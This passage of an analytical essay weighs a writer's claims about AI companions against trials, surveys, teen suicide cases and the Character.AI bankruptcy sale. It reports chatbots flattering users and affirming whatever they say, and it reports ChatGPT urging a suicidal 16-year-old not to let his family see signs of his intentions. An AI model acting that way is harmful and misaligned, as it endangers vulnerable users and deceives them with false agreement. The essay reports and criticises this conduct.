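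In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested responsiveness more directly. They altered the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, the warmer versions made people about six points sadder when conversations ended and made them feel about ten points more understood. They also made people want AI companionship more in future. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, because people disliked the most effusive one. The researchers found no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

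Dee separates responsiveness from depth, but the two are not independent here, since changing how the chatbot responded changed how attached people became. The researchers also let some of the models draw on earlier conversations. Participants noticed, but it made little difference to most outcomes. The way a companion responds may distinguish it from a character in a book more than its memory does.

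Only one of these trials used a companion app and compared it with something other than AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The more people wanted company, the more human they tended to find Replika, and those who found it more human reported larger effects on their relationships. The researchers could not assign these tendencies at random, so the links may not be causal.

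In a trial from November 2026, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became somewhat less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. The trial barely tested companionship, since 84.4 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. It still bears on Dee's comparison because some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to the chatbot. A machine that answers can displace this kind of human contact even when its users aren't infatuated with it, whereas novels and pop stars never competed for that contact.

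None of these trials compared a chatbot with a fan community, a novel or a human role-play partner. They can show how chatbots affect people, but Dee claims that attachment to chatbots resembles earlier attachments. Evidence of harm or harmlessness would not settle whether a chatbot boyfriend is a form of fandom, because old habits can be harmful and new ones can be harmless.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, comes closest to the missing comparison. In one set of experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard, which one-way media cannot offer. In another study, daily texting with a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.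 But watching YouTube for an experiment is a poor substitute for years of devotion to a character. A fairer test would recruit people who already love a character, then have some write stories about him, some role-play with another fan and some talk to a bot that plays him.

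## What does she say about replacement, harm and profit?

Dee expects AI companions to replace human partners for only a few people. In the undated Blaze Media article, she predicts four uses for AI boyfriends. Some fictosexuals and very committed fans will have them instead of human partners. Other people will play with them as they would with dolls or *The Sims*, which could become addictive but won't replace human contact. A third group will treat them as interactive erotica, which she thinks is the use most likely to catch on. Scammers will use them on the sort of people who believe a celebrity is messaging them on Instagram.

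She calls all of this "a proxy" for human companionship. She writes that no teenage girl has ever preferred Sherlock Holmes or a boy-band member to a real boyfriend. This is plausible for most fans but too strong as stated, because the first of her four groups is people who choose a character over a partner.

Dee's main evidence is a story from a 2007 article by Sherry Turkle. Turkle's friend Richard, who was severely disabled, told her that anyone in his position who wanted a robot was really "looking for a person and can't find one". He preferred even an aide who had hurt him on purpose to a robot, because she had a story he could find out about. Dee similarly reasons that men who have only an AI girlfriend probably can't find a human one. This makes lack of company the main explanation, which is hard to reconcile with her later view that loneliness is the wrong place to start.

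Some people seem unwilling to look for a partner rather than unable to find one. In *Love in the time of AI*, a review of James Muldoon's book *Love Machines*, Hughes (2026) describes Lamar, a young British man who turned to a chatbot called Julia after his girlfriend cheated on him with his best friend. He plans to adopt children and raise them with Julia, and he would tell them that humans can't really be trusted.

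The evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks thinks bonds with AI companions are a poor substitute even when people enjoy them. In the Pirate Wires essay, he warns Dee against "junk food intimacy", which satisfies without nourishing. You can eat potato chips for a week without starving, he says, "but you really shouldn't." Dee thinks the analogy works for masturbation, but she objects that calling AI companionship superficial ignores people's emotional, creative and spiritual reasons for it. This doesn't really answer Brooks, because he is talking about what people get from a chatbot, not why they want one. Dee was closer to his position in the Blaze Media article, where she described companions as "a temporary salve for loneliness" that could not replace the depth of another person.

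### What the surveys show

Dee predicted that AI companions would not become widespread substitutes for partners, but she set no deadline for the prediction. It has held up fairly well so far, although surveys define "companion" so differently that their headline figures are easy to misread.

The figure she quoted from CBS News, that more than 70 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, matches a survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children. According to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*, the survey covered 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, and 72 percent had tried a companion. The survey's definition, given in Robb's presentation of the results, included chatting about one's day and role-playing with characters from favorite shows, but not homework helpers. The survey counted use a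 few times a month as regular. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, the group's chief executive, James Steyer, says a generation is "replacing human connection with machines", but the share of teenagers who have tried a companion can't show that.

Gallup surveyed far more people and asked them about friendship directly. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33 percent said they had used AI as a companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one.

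Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers caution that they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else explains the link. They also couldn't establish whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them. In most countries, people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low.

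In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 American adults who had used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes. The center counts all such people as companion users, and they make up 27 percent of American adults who use the internet. Of those surveyed, 59 percent would rather talk to friends or family than to their AI, 27 percent valued the two equally, and 11 percent preferred the AI. That last group amounts to about 3 percent of adults online.

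Researcher Walter Pasquarelli's survey of Americans and Britons found a similar gap between use and attachment. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that nearly 80 percent of respondents aged 18 to 34 had some experience using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher rate. Axios gives no sample size.

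None of these figures measures how many people have stopped looking for a partner, which is what Dee's prediction is about. They do suggest that her four uses left out a common one, asking for advice. In the Elon survey, 53 percent of companion users said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, while only 9 percent said they had ever used it for sexual chat or role-play. Some people may not admit to sexual uses, and Dee's forecast was specifically about AI boyfriends. Still, asking for advice is neither play nor erotica, and Dee did this herself when she asked Claude about Cambodia.

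### More boyfriends than girlfriends?

In her Washington Examiner article, Dee predicted that more women would have AI boyfriends than men would have AI girlfriends. She argued that women care more than men about the parts of romance that don't require a body, and that they already make up most of the audience for romance fiction and related genres. She also thought women's imaginations could overcome the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human, more easily. In the Blaze Media article, she expected the same unease to limit the appeal of AI companions in general.

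Hughes reports the opposite pattern. She writes that research, which she doesn't name, suggests people seek AI girlfriends nearly ten times more than AI boyfriends. The wording suggests a count of internet searches, which would be weak evidence about who has a companion. Dee complained that the press talked almost entirely about AI girlfriends, and the better-known phrase will attract more searches. Searches could also miss some women, since one who role-plays with a vampire on Character.AI may never search for "AI boyfriend".

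Dee's forecast is unproven, but Hughes's figure is not enough to refute it. Settling the question would require a survey that recorded each user's gender, their companion's gender and whether the relationship was romantic.

### Two deaths

In her most contentious comparison, Dee likens Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, to Ricardo López, who killed himself in 1996 after becoming obsessed with the Icelandic singer Björk. The comparison appears in the August 2025 article for UnHerd, which misspells Setzer's surname as "Seltzer". She calls Setzer's death devastating, but thinks it shows that any intense parasocial relationship requires care, especially when the person is vulnerable, and not that AI companions are uniquely dangerous.

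López's case shows that a one-sided attachment could end in death long before chatbots. However, one death of each kind can't show how often such attachments end this way, so the risks could still be very unequal. The comparison also leaves out that Setzer's chatbot answered him, whereas Björk was not in conversation with López. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he died as a result of long and deeply intimate exchanges with the company's bots, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

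The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, shows why a chatbot's replies matter. He began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died the following April. Hughes reports that when Raine considered letting his family find a sign of his intentions so that someone would stop him, the chatbot urged him not to. An idol who ignores a fan can't talk him out of seeking help in this way. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

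Courts have not decided how much such replies contribute. Garcia settled her suit without a trial, and Axios reports that Character.AI reached settlements in January 2026 with several families whose children had died by suicide or come to other harm. According to Axios, courts did treat the chatbot as a product rather than protected speech, which makes it easier to hold a company liable for a chatbot's design.

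Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company still faces private lawsuits and investigations by American states and foreign regulators. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

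### Believing the chatbot

A few months before she wrote about Setzer, Dee argued in UnHerd on 14 April 2025 that people who treat ChatGPT as an all-knowing tool are at greater risk than people who treat it as a friend. She worries about users who ask it what to say in an argument or how to feel about a rude text message, until it becomes "the only opinion". She imagines a chatbot that recommends only Coca-Cola when someone asks what to drink. She considers role-play active because the user helps write the story. Someone who thinks a chatbot loves them may be lonely, she writes, but is "not passive".

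Her evidence is the trial by MIT and OpenAI, which she reads as showing that people who used ChatGPT for practical tasks became more emotionally dependent than people who used it socially. The trial supports her only in part. She leaves out that the people assigned personal topics, though less dependent, finished slightly lonelier. More importantly, the researchers measured emotional dependence, not how much of their thinking people had handed over to the chatbot. People can become attached to a chatbot without letting it think for them, and the reverse is also possible.

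Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, and their trial gives her better support for the idea that practical use does social harm, although it did not test whether participants had been deferring to AI. The number of people at risk could be large, since 68 percent of Gallup's respondents had asked AI for advice, about twice as many as had used it as a companion.

Dee separates companions from advisers too sharply. Her Claude was both, since she accepted his interpretation of her Cambodia fantasy. In the Elon survey, 39 percent of companion users agreed that AI understands them better than most people do, and that belief probably makes its advice harder to dismiss.

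She also notes that chatbots tend to flatter their users, which makes it dangerous to assume they are always right. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, told Axios that this is the hardest problem in companion AI, because the models affirm whatever a user tells them. A person who defers to such a chatbot may end up trusting their own first thought because it seems to have expert backing.

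That is especially worrying for someone who is losing touch with reality. Dee warned in April that people rarely discuss how AI companionship might interact with psychiatric conditions, "especially ones with psychotic features", and acknowledged that imaginative intimacy can become obsessive or destabilizing. Her August article mentions vulnerable people only briefly, in defending companions against the charge that they are uniquely dangerous. Her earlier warning implies a difference that the López comparison obscures, which is that a chatbot can explicitly agree with a delusional user, while a delusional fan has to find messages to himself in a singer's work.

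### Who owns the relationship?

Dee ends her August article by asking who profits from these relationships, and how. Her examples are Replika's paid upgrades and Character.AI's paid memory. Publishers and record companies have always made money from fans' devotion by selling books and albums, but companion apps can charge for the relationship itself, including the companion's memory of what the user said.

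She then asks who owns the intimacy between a user and a *Game of Thrones* chatbot, and answers that for Character.AI it is Google. This is wrong. Character.AI had close ties to Google but remained a separate company. In 2024 Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and dozens of their colleagues in a deal that Dupré values at $2.7 billion, and Garcia sued both companies. But the court document reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) names Character Technologies, not Google, as the bankrupt owner seeking to sell the assets.

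Her question now has a stranger answer, because Character.ai is being sold in bankruptcy. On 2 December 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company few users are likely to have heard of. It offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, apps and AI models, along with user accounts and chat histories. There are roughly 21 million American accounts, so the offer for the whole business comes to about $1.50 per account. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

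Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have objected to how users' data is handled. In October, 39 states and the District had set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract. Character.AI replies that it is not selling data to a data broker, that chats are moving so that people can keep using them, and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

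Many of the characters belong to somebody else, which raises a separate problem. Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter before becoming a bidder, according to The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company*. Disney has now won a $20 million license to some of the company's technology, excluding the app and the chat histories. A user's romance with a famous character can therefore depend on both the company that runs the bot and the company that owns the character. Fan fiction has always borrowed other people's characters too, but a fan who writes a love story in a notebook doesn't need either company to keep it.

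Dee is right to ask who profits, but it isn't obvious that anyone has made much money from the relationships themselves. Character.AI had no revenue when investors valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. Google paid far more for its deal than Smirks and Pangs has bid for the app and its users, so the technology and the people who built it were apparently worth more than the users' devotion.

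Companies also control whether a companion continues to exist. On 7 August 2025, four days after Dee's article appeared, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model many users had become attached to, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Dee had written in April 2025 that heavy users became distressed if ChatGPT's "personality" changed, as Replika's users had before them. Fans also grieve when a series ends, but they can watch the old episodes again, and a publisher can't change the characters in a novel a reader already owns.

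Dee's own experience suggests that users have some defense. She could rebuild her analyst in a new chat because part of him came from her prompt and her imagination, but only while Anthropic offered a model that would play him.

### Cruel companionship

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, are harsher on the companies. They adapt the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people's hopes for a good life keep them from making choices that would help them. They argue that companion apps promise intimacy but can't provide a reciprocal relationship, and leave users more dependent on the product. A lonely user wants to feel better, but a company that earns money from use can profit by keeping that user lonely, a conflict of interest they call an "engagement-wellbeing paradox".

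Dee shares Muldoon and Parke's suspicion of the companies but not their view of the attachment. She regards the desire as ordinary and asks who is exploiting it, whereas they think the product is bad for some users because of how companies design it. They also consider loneliness a social problem, made worse by cuts to mental health services and other public support, which companies then sell back to people as a matter of personal choice. Dee doesn't go that far when she asks about profit, and she objects to loneliness as an explanation, so she would disagree with them there.

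Muldoon and Parke exclude general-purpose chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT from their theory because, they argue, the companies behind them have different incentives. Dee's attachment to Claude is therefore not a counterexample, even though she paid for several accounts, got what she needed and left. The GPT-4o withdrawals also fall outside the theory, but they show that users can be at a company's mercy even when it never set out to sell them a companion.

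The paradox describes a company's incentives, and other evidence is needed to show that users end up worse off. In the one trial of Replika described earlier, three weeks of use made no significant difference to loneliness. That is a poor result for an app sold as a cure for loneliness, but it doesn't show that the app prolongs loneliness. Three weeks is also too short to test the paradox, which concerns people who have paid for a companion for years and might find it hard to leave.
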